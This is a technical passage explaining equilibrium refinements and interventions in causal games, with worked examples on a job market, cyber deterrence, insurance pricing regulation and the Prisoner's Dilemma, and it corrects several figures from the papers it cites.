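Subgame perfection requires robot two to patrol after a quick move and not after a slow one. Robot one then gets 2 either way, so in a subgame perfect equilibrium it can move slowly (payoffs of 2 and 6), move quickly (payoffs of 2 and 5), or mix the two in any proportion. If the first cell gave robot one 1.5, there would be no tie, and it would move slowly.

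### What trembling hands add

When an agent is indifferent between actions, a small chance that others make mistakes can make one action better than the others. Selten's second refinement, the *trembling-hand perfect equilibrium*, uses this. It considers perturbed versions of the game in which every agent must play each action, in every situation, with at least some small probability. A policy profile is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of Nash equilibria of these perturbed games as the required probabilities shrink to zero, for at least one way of shrinking them.

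Suppose robot two mistakenly fails to patrol after a quick move with probability ε, and mistakenly patrols after a slow one with probability ε′. Robot one's expected payoffs are

$$\text{quick: } 2(1-\varepsilon)+4\varepsilon=2+2\varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{slow: } 2(1-\varepsilon')+1\cdot\varepsilon'=2-\varepsilon'$$

Robot two's mistakes help a quick robot one and harm a slow one, so robot one moves quickly, however rare the mistakes are. The slow equilibrium is subgame perfect but not trembling-hand perfect. If the payoff in the first cell were 1.5, moving quickly would be worth 1.5 + 2.5ε, which is less than 2 − ε′ when both probabilities are small, so robot one would move slowly. Anyone who uses trembling-hand perfection to break a tie should first check that the payoffs are accurate enough for the tie to be real.

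Considering trembles can also settle the choice between equilibria when there are no subgames to examine. The 2021 paper by Hammond and colleagues describes two governments whose security agencies each use an algorithm to decide whether to launch a cyber-attack on the other, without seeing the other's decision. Both attacking is a Nash equilibrium, and so is neither attacking. An agency gains nothing by attacking if the other holds back, but does better by attacking if the other attacks. If there is any chance that the other side will attack by mistake, each agency does better to attack, so only the equilibrium in which both attack is trembling-hand perfect.

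More generally, in games with two agents this refinement excludes every weakly dominated policy, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Whether that makes the prediction more realistic depends on the agents. Two governments that have kept the peace for years may have good reason to think an accidental attack is much less likely than the mathematics requires, or may have reasons for restraint that the payoffs don't include.

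Unlike subgame perfection, trembling-hand perfection gives the same answers in a causal game and in the matching tree. In the example of the vacancy for graduates, a few workers would go to university by mistake. The firm would then meet some graduates and want to hire them, so its threat to reject them fails in the tree as well.

### Why the job-market game keeps all its equilibria

In the original job-market game, neither refinement removes any of the three families of equilibria. The worker's and the firm's decision rules depend on each other, so any subdiagram that contains one decision must contain the other. Subgame perfection therefore rules nothing out, because neither decision can be solved separately.

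In one equilibrium, nobody goes to university and the firm plans to reject graduates. This plan is an empty threat only if the firm would regret carrying it out, and that depends on who the unexpected graduate is. If the graduate is probably lazy, rejecting them is sensible. The follower in the leader-follower game has no such uncertainty, because it sees B and knows exactly what each reply is worth.

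Trembles mean that the firm meets a few graduates, but the definition allows any pattern of mistakes. If lazy workers go to university by mistake more than twice as often as hard-working ones, a graduate is hard-working with probability below ⅓, and the firm prefers to reject. If both types make the mistake equally often, the firm prefers to hire. If lazy workers make it exactly twice as often, the firm is indifferent and may hire graduates with any probability. The same argument applies to how the firm treats candidates without a degree when everybody is supposed to have one. In the part-university equilibrium, the firm already meets candidates with and without degrees, and slight adjustments to the two rules preserve the indifference that the equilibrium requires.

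To narrow the predictions further, an analyst would have to make assumptions about what the firm believes when it is surprised, because neither the graph nor the payoffs determine those beliefs.

### Agents who forget

Before choosing among equilibria, one should check that the game has any. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in every finite game if agents may use *mixed policies*. An agent with a mixed policy randomises once, at the beginning, over plans for the whole game. In a causal game, an agent normally randomises separately at each decision, which game theorists call a *behavioural policy*. If agents forget what they earlier knew or did, the game may have no equilibrium in behavioural policies.

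Consider a forgetful spy who has to hide the two halves of a key, one on Monday and one on Tuesday. On each day the spy chooses the north or the south site, and on Tuesday no longer remembers Monday's choice. A searcher then looks at one site. The spy gets 1 if both halves are at the same site and the searcher looks at the other. Otherwise the searcher gets 1. Let p and q be the probabilities that the spy chooses north on Monday and on Tuesday, and r the probability that the searcher looks north. The spy's expected payoff is

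$$pq(1-r)+(1-p)(1-q)r$$

For any r, the only policies that maximise this are choosing north both times or south both times, because any other combination risks separating the halves. But if the spy always chooses north, the searcher looks north, and the spy would do better to choose south. The same happens with north and south swapped. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies.

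If everyone tosses a fair coin at every decision, no player can gain by changing the rule for just one decision. The spy gets ¼, but would get ½ by choosing north on both Monday and Tuesday. The coin-tossing profile is therefore a rational outcome if each decision has to be a best response separately, but it isn't a Nash equilibrium.

A mixed policy solves the spy's problem. The spy tosses a coin before Monday to choose a site and uses it on both days, while the searcher looks north half the time. Each then gets ½ and neither can do better. But this policy assumes that something carries the result of the coin toss from Monday to Tuesday, and nothing in the original graph can. Hammond and colleagues note that behavioural policies respect the independences in the graph, which is one reason to prefer them when they suffice.

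Behavioural policies suffice if every agent has *perfect recall*, meaning that at each decision it observes its own earlier actions and everything it observed when taking them. Any mixed policy of such an agent has a behavioural policy that produces the same probabilities. Under the weaker condition of sufficient recall (no cycle among any agent's own rules), there is a subgame perfect equilibrium in behavioural policies, which backward induction can find. The spy lacks sufficient recall because the best site on each day, Monday or Tuesday, depends on the rule for the other day.

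If any agent lacks sufficient recall, there may be no subgame perfect equilibrium, even in mixed policies. Fox proposes using mixed policies or *correlated equilibria* for games with agents who are forgetful or absent-minded (unable to tell whether they have already faced a decision). In a correlated equilibrium, agents receive recommended actions based on a random signal, and no agent gains by ignoring its recommendation.

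### An application to deterrence

Subgame perfection suits the study of deterrence, because a threat deters only if the other side believes it. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (Vonk, Kononova and colleagues, 2026) models a state that fears a cyber-attack on its power grids, ports and other infrastructure. The state picks one of five measures or does nothing, and the adversary then decides whether to attack. The measures are sharing intelligence with allies, improving cyber resilience across society, offensive cyber operations, restricting foreign suppliers' access to the market, and announcing how the state would respond.

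No one has good data on the costs and effects of these measures, so the researchers set probability distributions for them based on the literature and the judgement of seven mostly junior analysts, then drew 1,000 sets of values. The typical cost ranged from $150 million for intelligence sharing to $400 million for market restrictions, and the worst kind of attack did about $1 billion of damage.

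The researchers analysed each set of values twice. In the first analysis, they treated the adversary's decision as a chance variable, with an estimated probability of attack after each measure. Market restrictions were most often the best measure. In the second, the adversary chose its own best action, and they computed the subgame perfect equilibrium to exclude empty threats to attack whatever the defender chose.

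| Measure in equilibrium | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence sharing | 697 | 15 |
| Market restrictions | 110 | 0 |
| Cyber resilience | 98 | 1 |
| Offensive operations | 76 | 3 |
| Open messaging | 0 | 0 |
| No measure | 0 | 0 |

Intelligence sharing is now the best choice in 712 of 1,000 cases, and the adversary attacks in only 19. Vonk and colleagues explain that a defender who knows the adversary's payoffs can choose the cheapest measure that deters an attack, and so needs market restrictions only when nothing cheaper works.

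The result depends heavily on the structure of the game. The adversary observes the defender's measure before deciding, yet the paper describes intelligence sharing as a measure the defender doesn't communicate to the adversary. A measure the adversary can't see can't deter it in the way the equilibrium requires. The adversary's payoff depends only on the damage it does and the cost of attacking, so a measure can deter only by limiting the damage, which helps explain why open messaging never wins. The defender has no second move in which to retaliate, so the model can't show whether a threat of punishment is credible. The 981 peaceful outcomes are a count of simulated cases, not an estimate of how often real states would hold back.

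### Which concept for which question

In a causal game, plans for situations that would otherwise never arise also matter because an intervention can bring those situations about. Suppose both players of the observed leader-follower game have settled on their policies, and an outsider then forces the leader to play B. If they had settled on the equilibrium with the empty threat, the follower plays L and the payoffs are 1 and 0. If they had settled on the subgame perfect equilibrium, the payoffs are 3 and 2. A plan that made no difference to the follower's expected payoff before the intervention now determines both players' payoffs.

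| Kind of game or question | Suitable concept | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Agents act without seeing each other's moves | Nash equilibrium | Whether an equilibrium relies on a weakly dominated policy |
| Agents see earlier moves and know what each reply is worth | Subgame perfect equilibrium | Whether the graph has subgames that the tree lacks |
| An agent is indifferent, or mistakes are likely | Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium | Whether the payoffs are accurate enough to trust the tie |
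| An action reveals something hidden, as a degree does | All Nash equilibria, with the range of answers | What an agent would believe after a surprise |
| An agent forgets its own moves or observations | Mixed policies or correlated equilibrium | What could carry the shared random signal |

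## Interventions made before or after agents choose their policies

Hammond and colleagues distinguish two kinds of intervention. Agents know of a *pre-policy intervention* before they choose their policies, and can adapt to it. A *post-policy intervention* changes the game after policies are fixed, so no agent adapts. For example, a firm that learns of a new scholarship scheme before programming its hiring system may decide that a degree is no longer good evidence about a candidate. If the firm has already programmed the system, it can't adapt it to the scheme. These definitions cover changes known to everyone or to no one. Mishra and colleagues later extended them to changes that only some agents know about.

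### Two ways to compute an effect

In the mechanised graph, a pre-policy intervention acts on a mechanism variable, so it can alter the decision rules that respond to that mechanism. A post-policy intervention acts on an object-level variable. It leaves every decision rule unchanged because no arrow runs from an object-level variable to a mechanism.

To compute the effect of a post-policy intervention:

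1. Find the rational outcomes of the original game.
2. Take one of them and put its decision rules into the graph as probability tables. The game is now a causal Bayesian network.
3. Replace the tables of the variables intervened on, and cut or add arrows to match.
4. Compute the quantity of interest, then repeat from step 2 for each of the other outcomes.

To compute the effect of a pre-policy intervention:

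1. Replace the mechanism. For a chance or utility variable, this means a new probability table. For a decision, it means a new rationality relation, and a relation that allows only one rule dictates that rule to the agent.
2. Redraw the graph if the change affects what agents observe or care about.
3. Find the rational outcomes of the changed game.
4. Compute the quantity of interest under each of them.

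Both procedures fit one definition. If $\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{I}})$ is the set of rational outcomes of the game $\mathcal{M}$ after the intervention $\mathcal{I}$, the answer to a question about the variables **X** is

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\mathcal{R}}(\mathbf{x}_{\mathcal{I}})=\{\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(\mathbf{x}_{\mathcal{I}}):\pi\in\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{I}})\}$$

If the intervention is entirely post-policy, $\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{I}})$ equals $\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{M})$, the set for the original game. In the deterrence example of Vonk and colleagues, allies force a state to warn explicitly. This intervention is entirely post-policy because both sides have chosen their policies before the allies intervene.

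Hammond and colleagues note that earlier work treated replacing a variable's probability table as changing its mechanism. They call the two essentially equivalent for a single agent with sufficient recall, but even then the results can differ. For example, someone who packs a bag before seeing the sky will take an umbrella if they know the chance of rain has risen, and will get wet if they don't know.

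*Causality and Game Theory* (Smithline, 2025) describes the post-policy effect of a change as its direct effect, with behaviour held fixed, while the pre-policy effect also includes the agents' adjustment. People who don't say which effect they mean can easily misunderstand each other.

### Sending the worker to university

Suppose somebody forces the worker in the job-market game to go to university, whatever their temperament, and the firm doesn't know. This is the post-policy intervention do(D¹ = university). A hard worker loses 1 by going and a lazy one loses 2, so the average cost is 3/2. If the firm hires graduates with probability h, the worker's expected payoff is

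$$5h-\tfrac{3}{2}$$

The value of h depends on which equilibrium the worker and firm had reached. In the part-university and all-university equilibria, the firm hires every graduate, so h = 1 and the worker gets 7/2. In the no-university equilibria, the firm never expected to meet a graduate, so h can be any probability q. The worker's payoff can then be any value from −3/2, if the firm rejects every graduate, to 7/2, if it hires them all. Hammond and colleagues list only these two endpoints.

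Keeping the intervention secret can also lower the firm's payoff. The graduate is hard-working with probability ½, so hiring is worth ½ and rejecting is worth −½. A firm that had planned to reject graduates therefore gets 1 less than it would by hiring.

Now suppose the firm knows that every worker must go to university. This is a pre-policy intervention on the worker's decision rule. The firm solves its problem again, finds that a graduate is hard-working with probability ½, and hires. The worker gets 5 − 3/2 = 7/2. The firm's rule for candidates without a degree can be anything, but it doesn't affect the result because every candidate has a degree.

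The third calculation concerns an announced lottery, which sends each worker to university with probability ½ regardless of temperament. Graduates and non-graduates are then equally likely to be hard-working. Since μ = ½ in both groups, the firm hires everybody. The worker pays the average cost of university half the time:

$$5-\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{3}{2}=\tfrac{17}{4}$$

The question makes sense only as an intervention. We could not have based a prediction on observing this decision rule, because no equilibrium of the original game contains it. A hard worker who knew that the firm hires everyone would stay at home.

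Running the same lottery in secret isolates the effect of the announcement. In the part-university equilibrium, the firm still hires non-graduates only ⅘ of the time, so the worker's expected payoff is ½ · 5 + ½ · 4 − ¾ = 15/4. In the other two families of equilibria, the firm hires one group for certain and the other with probability q, so the expected payoff is 7/4 + 5q/2. This payoff ranges from 7/4 to 17/4 if nobody was going to university. If everybody was, q is at most ⅗, so it ranges from 7/4 to 13/4.

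| Change to the worker's choice | Worker's payoff if the firm doesn't know | Worker's payoff if the firm knows |
|---|---|---|
| University for everyone | −3/2 to 7/2 | 7/2 |
| Fifty-fifty lottery | 7/4 to 17/4 | 17/4 |

In this game, the worker never loses when the firm knows the truth, because the firm's best response is then to hire, which is what the worker wants. This does not hold for games in general.

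### Why the answer is a set

A question about a game has one answer for each equilibrium, so the payoff of a worker secretly sent to university can be anything from −3/2 to 7/2.

One can measure how much a post-policy intervention changes a payoff by comparing the same equilibrium before and after the change. The effect of a pre-policy intervention is harder to measure because the agents end up in a new equilibrium, and no rule determines which old one to compare it with. For example, whether the announced lottery helps the worker depends on which equilibrium the agents started in. The lottery gives the worker 17/4, which is ¾ less than in the no-university equilibria, ¼ more than in the part-university equilibrium and ¾ more than in the all-university equilibria.

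Hammond and colleagues suggest reporting such results by listing the answer for every equilibrium or giving only the bounds. They also suggest asking whether a statement holds in all equilibria or in at least one, which often yields a clear answer even when the numbers vary. For example, secretly forcing the worker to go to university doesn't raise the worker's payoff in any equilibrium. The payoff falls by at least 3/2 where nobody was going, falls by ½ in the part-university equilibrium, and stays the same where everybody was already going.

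A probability distribution over equilibria reduces the set to a single average. In the no-university family, treating all values of q as equally likely gives an expected payoff of 1 for the worker sent there in secret. But nothing in the game justifies treating them as equally likely, so anyone who reports this average should also state the assumption.

The remaining option is to include in the model how agents arrive at one equilibrium. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) does this by including an equilibrium concept and a selection rule in the model of a game, alongside the players, actions and payoffs. An intervention can replace the equation for a variable, change a payoff, add or remove players, or change the selection rule. In each case one solves the system again, as for a pre-policy intervention.

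Treating the selection rule as something one can change explains how a new convention can have effects. If workers and firms in the job-market game moved from the no-university equilibrium to the all-university one, the worker's payoff would fall from 5 to 7/2 with no change in anyone's preferences. The *logit equilibrium*, one of the equilibrium concepts that Dadgostari and Nazemi allow, can also remove the ambiguity about which equilibrium is played. In it, an agent picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(λ × expected payoff), and there is only one equilibrium if λ is small enough, which makes choices noisy. This requires assuming how noisy the agents are. Their graphical test for independence also requires the parts of the system to have unique solutions, so it doesn't automatically apply to a game with several equilibria.

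### Information, not chronology

Hammond and colleagues remark that pre-policy and post-policy interventions, despite their names, differ in the information agents have when they make their decisions, not in the chronology of play. We can separate information from chronology in the leader-follower game, where neither player sees the other's move. Without intervention, the players choose (T, L) and get payoffs of 2 and 1. In the intervention, an outsider makes the leader play B.

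If the outsider tampers with the leader's controls before anyone chooses a policy, and tells nobody, the follower still expects T and plays L, so the payoffs are 1 and 0. These are the same payoffs as for an intervention made after the policies are chosen.

Suppose instead that the players choose their policies in summer, and that a law passed in spring will force the leader to play B in autumn. The law takes effect after the players choose their policies, but the follower already knows about it and plays R. The payoffs are 3 and 2, as for a pre-policy intervention.

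| When the outsider's change takes effect | Does the follower know of it when choosing a policy? | Follower plays | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the players choose policies | no | L | 1, 0 |
| Before the players choose policies | yes | R | 3, 2 |
| After the players choose policies | no | L | 1, 0 |
| After the players choose policies | yes | R | 3, 2 |

The date an intervention takes effect does not affect the payoffs, so an analyst who knows when a regulation came into force still has to find out when the firms heard about it.

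Agents may also suspect that a change is coming without being certain. If the follower thinks the outsider will force B with probability p, and expects T otherwise, then its expected payoff is 1 − p from L and 2p from R, so it switches to R once p exceeds ⅓. Neither type of intervention describes this case, but one can model it by adding a chance variable for whether the outsider acts, which makes the follower's uncertainty part of the game it knows it is playing.

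Advance knowledge matters here because the follower can't see the leader's move. If it could, and had chosen the subgame perfect reply to each move, it would play R after B in all four rows of the table.

### What would have happened otherwise

*Counterfactual* questions combine an observation of what happened with an intervention that didn't happen. For example, what payoff would a worker who didn't go to university have received if they had gone? To answer this, we keep what we learned about the worker from the observation and then change their education.

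The standard method for ordinary causal models moves all randomness into background variables, so that every other variable is an exact function of its parents and its own background variable. Hammond and colleagues define *structural causal games* in the same way and adapt the method to them:

1. For each rational outcome consistent with the observation, update the probabilities of the background variables.
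2. Apply the intervention, and work out again any decision rules that respond to it.
3. Compute the quantity of interest with the updated probabilities and the new rules.

The question about the worker who stayed away is post-policy, so all the rules stay fixed. The all-university equilibria don't apply, because nobody stays away in them. In the part-university equilibrium, a worker without a degree is lazy with probability ⅔. Had this worker gone, the firm would have hired them, and their expected payoff would have been 5 − (⅓ · 1 + ⅔ · 2) = 10/3. This is less than the 7/2 expected for a worker picked at random, because lazy workers find university harder. In the no-university equilibria, staying away reveals nothing about the worker, and the answer is again 5q − 3/2. The paper by Hammond and colleagues gives 7/2 as the only answer, but among the equilibria they list, this is correct only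 when nobody goes to university and q = 1.

Agents who randomise raise a further difficulty, because a decision rule doesn't specify how they do it. For example, a firm might hire graduates with probability ½ and other candidates with probability ⅘. It could draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each candidate and hire those who fall below the threshold for their group. A rejected non-graduate must then have drawn a number above ⅘, and would have been rejected with a degree as well. If the firm instead makes a separate draw for each group, the same person would have had an even chance of being hired with a degree. The decision rule is the same in both cases, but the counterfactual is different. When the modeller doesn't know how an agent randomises, Hammond and colleagues assume separate draws for each rule and each situation.

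For a pre-policy counterfactual, one must also decide how much of the actual equilibrium to carry over. Suppose we know that the worker's rule is never to go to university, and ask what would happen if the rule were always to go and the firm knew it. Hammond and colleagues describe two principles:

- The *simplicity principle* works out every decision rule again. What we learned about the actual equilibrium has no bearing on the new one.
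- The *closest possible world principle* keeps every decision rule that the intervention doesn't affect, and works out only the others.

Both principles give 7/2 here, because the firm has to reconsider its hiring rule in any case. They can disagree in games where some agents act independently of the change. Suppose two manufacturers have settled on one of two equally good plug designs, and a shop then sets its prices. We observe the first design and ask what would have happened if the shop had paid a tax that doesn't concern the manufacturers. The simplicity principle again allows the equilibrium in which they chose the second design, although the tax gives them no reason to, whereas the closest possible world principle keeps the design we observed.

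The closest possible world principle can require keeping a rule even if it can be reached from the intervention by following arrows, because such a rule may still not change. In the leader-follower game, for example, T is the leader's best choice whatever rule somebody imposes on the follower. The algorithm of Hammond and colleagues therefore goes through the groups of mutually dependent rules in order. As well as the unreachable rules, it keeps any group whose set of rational responses is the same before and after the intervention. The rest of their paper uses the simplicity principle, which is easier to compute and closer to earlier work.

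### A case study in insurance pricing

Hammond and colleagues apply these methods to a proposal by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator. Home insurers were attracting new customers with low prices, then raising the prices at renewal. Customers who never switched paid more, and the others spent time and effort switching. The FCA proposed to ban insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices.

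The model has two firms and one customer. Each firm quotes a price, knowing which firm insures the customer now but not whether the customer is savvy or inert. The customer then renews, switches or goes without insurance. Savvy customers can switch at a cost of £38, while inert ones never switch. Using data for 2013–18, the researchers put the cost of providing a policy at £206, its value to the customer at £296 and the share of savvy customers at 72%. They assume 60% of customers are with the first firm.

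Before the ban, each firm charges £206 to win a customer from its rival and £244 to renew. The £38 difference equals the cost of switching. The ban is a pre-policy intervention because firms learn of it before they set their prices. It restricts each firm to pricing rules that ignore where the customer is insured, which removes two arrows from the graph. One can't compute a post-policy effect by keeping the old rules, because the ban makes them illegal.

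| | Before | After the ban | Ban plus free switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price for a switching customer | £206 | £250 | £224 |
| Price for a renewing customer | £244 | £288 (first firm) or £250 (second firm) | £224 |
| Customer's average benefit after all costs | £52 | £23.20 | £72 |

The FCA expected fewer customers to switch, prices to rise for switchers and fall for renewing customers, and customers to be better off on average. In the model, both switchers and renewing customers pay more, and the average customer loses £28.80. (The paper gives £28.88, but 0.6 · 8 + 0.4 · 46 is 23.2, not 23.12.) Hammond and colleagues explain that with 28% of customers inert and switching expensive for the rest, firms gain more from raising prices for loyal customers than from competing for new ones. If the regulator also eliminates the cost of switching, everyone pays £224 and the average customer gains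 £20.

The ban's effect on switching depends on how one treats multiple equilibria. Savvy customers are indifferent between renewing and switching, so Hammond and colleagues count four possible outcomes before the ban, with 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72% of customers switching, and two after it, with 0% or 43.2%. Giving each outcome equal weight, they find that the ban reduces average switching from 36% to 21.6%.

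However, the prices don't satisfy the definition of Nash equilibrium. After the ban, the first firm's savvy customers can renew for £288 or switch for £250 + £38, so they are indifferent. If they renew, the second firm can win them by charging £249, which raises its expected profit from 0.4 · 44 = £17.60 to 0.832 · 43 ≈ £35.78. If they switch, the first firm can keep them by charging £287, which raises its profit from 0.168 · 82 ≈ £13.78 to 0.6 · 81 = £48.60. If only some of them switch, at least one firm still gains from a £1 cut. The £224 price is open to the same undercutting, and the prices before the ban are stable only if nearly all savvy customers renew. The case study shows how to express a regulator's hypotheses as questions about a causal game, but its figures aren't evidence about what the ban would do.

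### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), Robert Lucas objected to using statistical relationships estimated from past data to forecast the effects of new policies. He argued that these relationships partly reflect people's decision rules, which were sensible responses to the old policy. When people understand that the policy has changed, they change their rules, and the estimated relationships no longer hold.

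For example, suppose an econometrician studies the part-university equilibrium of the job-market game and correctly finds that firms hire all graduates and 80% of other candidates. The government then announces the university lottery. Using the estimated hiring rates, the econometrician forecasts an expected payoff of 15/4 for the worker. The actual expected payoff is 17/4, because graduates' hiring advantage depended on who chose to get a degree, and firms respond to the lottery by hiring everyone.

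In causal-game terms, the econometrician has computed a post-policy effect for a pre-policy intervention. The forecast would have been right if the government had held the lottery in secret. When people know about a policy, forecasting its effect requires a model of what the policy doesn't change, such as preferences and the share of hard workers, and working out the new decision rules from that model. This was also Lucas's remedy. It relies on knowing the payoffs and on the agents reaching an equilibrium of the new game, and past hiring rates alone can't establish either.

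### How settable systems differ

*Settable systems*, which Halbert White and Karim Chalak introduced in 2009, also extend causal models to agents who optimise and respond to each other. Each variable that one can intervene on has a *response*, which is the value its own equation produces, and a *setting*, which is the value that enters the equations of other variables. Separating the two lets the model represent loops, such as two agents each responding to the other.

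Because settable systems specify the agents' algorithms and how an equilibrium is selected, Hammond and colleagues conclude that a settable system in effect considers a single policy profile. Dadgostari and Nazemi, however, say that White and Chalak's framework allows several fixed points, which are states where every variable agrees with its own equation. The two descriptions are compatible if the equations can have several solutions and the model includes a procedure for selecting one.

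Specifying such a procedure and its starting point turns the range of answers into a single number. Suppose the worker and the firm in the job-market game take turns revising their decision rules, and change only the parts where they would gain by doing so. If the firm starts by hiring everyone, the worker never goes to university and the firm has no reason to change its rule. A worker secretly sent to university would then get 7/2. If the firm starts by hiring only candidates without a degree, the worker again never goes, so the firm never has a reason to stop rejecting graduates. A worker secretly sent to university would then get −3/2.

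A modeller who knows how the agents learn can therefore get a more precise answer from a settable system. Hammond and colleagues consider these systems better suited to studying the details of an optimisation or machine-learning process.

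## Interventions that only some agents know about

Often only some agents learn of a change. Suppose that in the job-market game a rival begins recruiting hard-working candidates, so their share falls from ½ to ¼, and only the firm hears of it. If nobody was going to university, a candidate without a degree is now hard-working with probability ¼. This is below the ⅓ at which the firm is indifferent, so the firm rejects everyone, and workers who expected a job get nothing.

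The effect of the change depends on which equilibrium the worker and the firm had settled on and on who knows about the change. The table gives the worker's expected payoff after the change, assuming that the firm knows the worker's old rule and that, if only the worker learns of the change, the worker knows that the firm hasn't.

| Equilibrium before the change | Nobody hears | Only the worker hears | Only the firm hears |
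|---|---|---|---|
| No university | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Part university | 4 | 4 | ½ |
| All university | 13/4 | 13/4 | −7/4 |

The last case is the worst: the firm rejects all its graduates, whose degrees cost them an average of ¼ · 1 + ¾ · 2 = 7/4. The news is of no use to a worker who hears it alone, because the share of hard workers affects the worker only through the firm's hiring rule. The worker therefore needs to find out whether the firm knows.

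If the worker and the firm both know about the intervention, they need a new equilibrium, and there are two. In the first, nobody goes to university and the firm rejects everybody, so the worker gets 0. In the second, all hard workers and ⅔ of lazy ones go, and the firm hires ⅖ of graduates and nobody else. A graduate is then hard-working with probability ⅓. Lazy workers get 0 whether or not they go, and hard workers get 1, so the worker's average payoff is ¼.

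Hammond and colleagues could combine pre-policy and post-policy interventions in one question, but all the agents adapted to the pre-policy interventions and none adapted to the post-policy ones. Mishra and colleagues removed that restriction by giving each agent its own subset of the interventions to take into account.

### Building blocks

An intervention in a mechanised graph can act on an object-level variable or a mechanism variable, and it can either fix the variable's value or change how that value is determined. Combining these two distinctions gives four basic kinds of intervention, and earlier examples illustrate each.

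| Variable | Fix its value | Change how its value comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Object-level | Secretly send every worker to university | Secretly hold a lottery for university |
| Mechanism | Announce a lottery, which dictates the worker's decision rule | Ban some pricing rules and let insurers choose among the rest |

An agent's choice of policy can be treated the same way. Once the agent has chosen a rule, an analyst can fix the mechanism variable Π_D to that rule, so that the variable no longer responds to anything that happens later. A single sequence of operations can therefore include both changes to the game and choices of policy.

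Mishra and colleagues claim that their set of primitive interventions is sound and complete. Soundness means that every combination of the primitives is a legitimate intervention on a causal game. Completeness means that some combination of them reproduces any intervention, however complicated. The result concerns which interventions can be expressed, so it doesn't guarantee that the changed game has a rational outcome, or only one, and it doesn't determine which agents know about the intervention.

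### One ordered list

The order of interventions and policy choices can represent which agents know about which interventions. An agent takes account of interventions made before it chooses its policy, but not later ones. Interventions are all pre-policy if they come before every policy choice, and all post-policy if they come after every policy choice.

Some mixed cases only require putting the choices and interventions in a suitable order. If Alice sees a tax but Bob doesn't, Bob chooses first, then the tax is introduced, then Alice chooses. This works whenever the agents can be ordered so that each sees at least what the previous one saw.

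It fails if Alice sees only a tax and Bob sees only a subsidy, because whoever chooses second would see both. Mishra and colleagues solve this with *inverse interventions*, which undo a change made earlier. The sequence becomes:

1. Bring in the tax.
2. Alice chooses her policy.
3. Remove the tax and bring in the subsidy.
4. Bob chooses his policy.
5. Bring the tax back.

The last step matters because Alice and Bob will both have to pay the tax. The tax is removed temporarily only so that Bob's choice does not depend on it.

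In general, let $\mathcal{I}$ be the set of all interventions and $\mathcal{I}^i$ the set that agent $i$ sees. Between the choices of agents $i$ and $i + 1$, the analyst undoes the interventions in $\mathcal{I}^i \setminus \mathcal{I}^{i+1}$ and applies those in $\mathcal{I}^{i+1} \setminus \mathcal{I}^i$. After the last agent has chosen, the analyst applies the interventions in $\mathcal{I}$ that are not already in force. With $n$ agents and $m$ interventions, this takes at most $m(n + 1)$ changes to the game, so a finite list of changes can express any pattern of which agents see which interventions.

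The inverse of an intervention has to restore exactly what was there before. To undo do(D¹ = university), for example, the analyst needs a record of D¹'s old table and the arrows into D¹. If two interventions change the same table, the analyst has to undo the later one first or rebuild the table from the original game.

### The algorithm

The input is a causal game, an ordered list of groups of agents with the interventions that each group sees, and a question about some of the variables. The theorem requires the following steps:

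1. Take the next group on the list. Apply the interventions it sees and undo any others still in force.
2. Find the rational outcomes of the game as it now stands. Rules fixed in earlier rounds count as probability tables, like those of chance variables.
3. For each rational outcome, fix the rules of the agents in this group. Leave everyone else's rules open, since those agents will choose in their own rounds.
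4. Repeat from step 1 until every agent has a policy.
5. Apply the interventions that remain, and compute the answer in the resulting Bayesian network.

If step 2 yields several outcomes, the calculation branches, and the answer is again a set.

The pseudo-code in the preprint by Mishra and colleagues has the middle steps of this loop in the wrong order. It fixes a group's policies before applying the interventions that group is meant to see, so every group chooses without knowing about them. The preprint's record lists only the version of 13 June 2024.

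The simplest test is an intervention that everyone sees. Suppose an outsider tells both players in the leader-follower game that the leader must play B. Both players then form one group. The correct payoffs are 3 and 2, but fixing the policies first gives 1 and 0, as if neither player had heard the announcement. Implementations of the method should follow the theorem.

### A reward that only Alice has heard of

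Mishra and colleagues illustrate partial visibility with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Alice and Bob each cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each payoff pair lists Alice's payoff first.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| Alice defects | 0, −5 | −2, −2 |

Defecting is better for each player whatever the other does, so both defect and their total payoff is −4. Alice then comes to believe that mutual cooperation pays each player 0 instead of −1, but Bob has not heard about this.

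Bob still defects. When Alice solves the game with the reward, she finds two equilibria. In one, both cooperate, and neither gains by switching because a lone defector also gets 0. In the other, both defect, and a player who switched to cooperation would get −5 instead of −2. No equilibrium involves randomising, because a player with any doubt that the other will cooperate strictly prefers to defect.

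Alice therefore cooperates in one equilibrium and defects in the other. Giving the two equal weight, and combining each with Bob's defection, yields

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-5+0)+\tfrac{1}{2}(-2-2)=-4.5$$

The reward for cooperation lowers the expected total payoff from −4 to −4.5, the figure given in the paper, although nobody ever collects the reward. Alice's expected payoff falls from −2 to −3.5, while Bob's rises from −2 to −1.

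The result is fragile because it assumes equal weights. Without that assumption, the answer is the set {−5, −4}. Cooperation is also weakly dominated, even with the reward, because it gives Alice 0 or −5, while defecting gives her 0 or −2. Requiring trembling-hand perfection therefore rules out cooperation, and the total is −4, as before.

One of the paper's two proposed implementations doesn't produce the published figure of −4.5. Bob's rule is already fixed at "defect" when Alice chooses. If she responds to that rule, as step 2 requires, she compares −5 from cooperating with −2 from defecting, and defects, so the total stays at −4. Reversing the order does produce −4.5: apply the reward, solve the game, keep Alice's rule, undo the reward, and let Bob choose. Bob now responds to Alice's rule, but this doesn't affect the result because he defects whatever her rule is.

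### What later agents learn

The two orders give different results because, when the rules are fixed group by group, later agents respond to the rules already chosen as well as to the interventions they are supposed to see. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means Alice knows Bob's rule. In other games, later agents can detect a secret intervention from its effect on another agent's behaviour.

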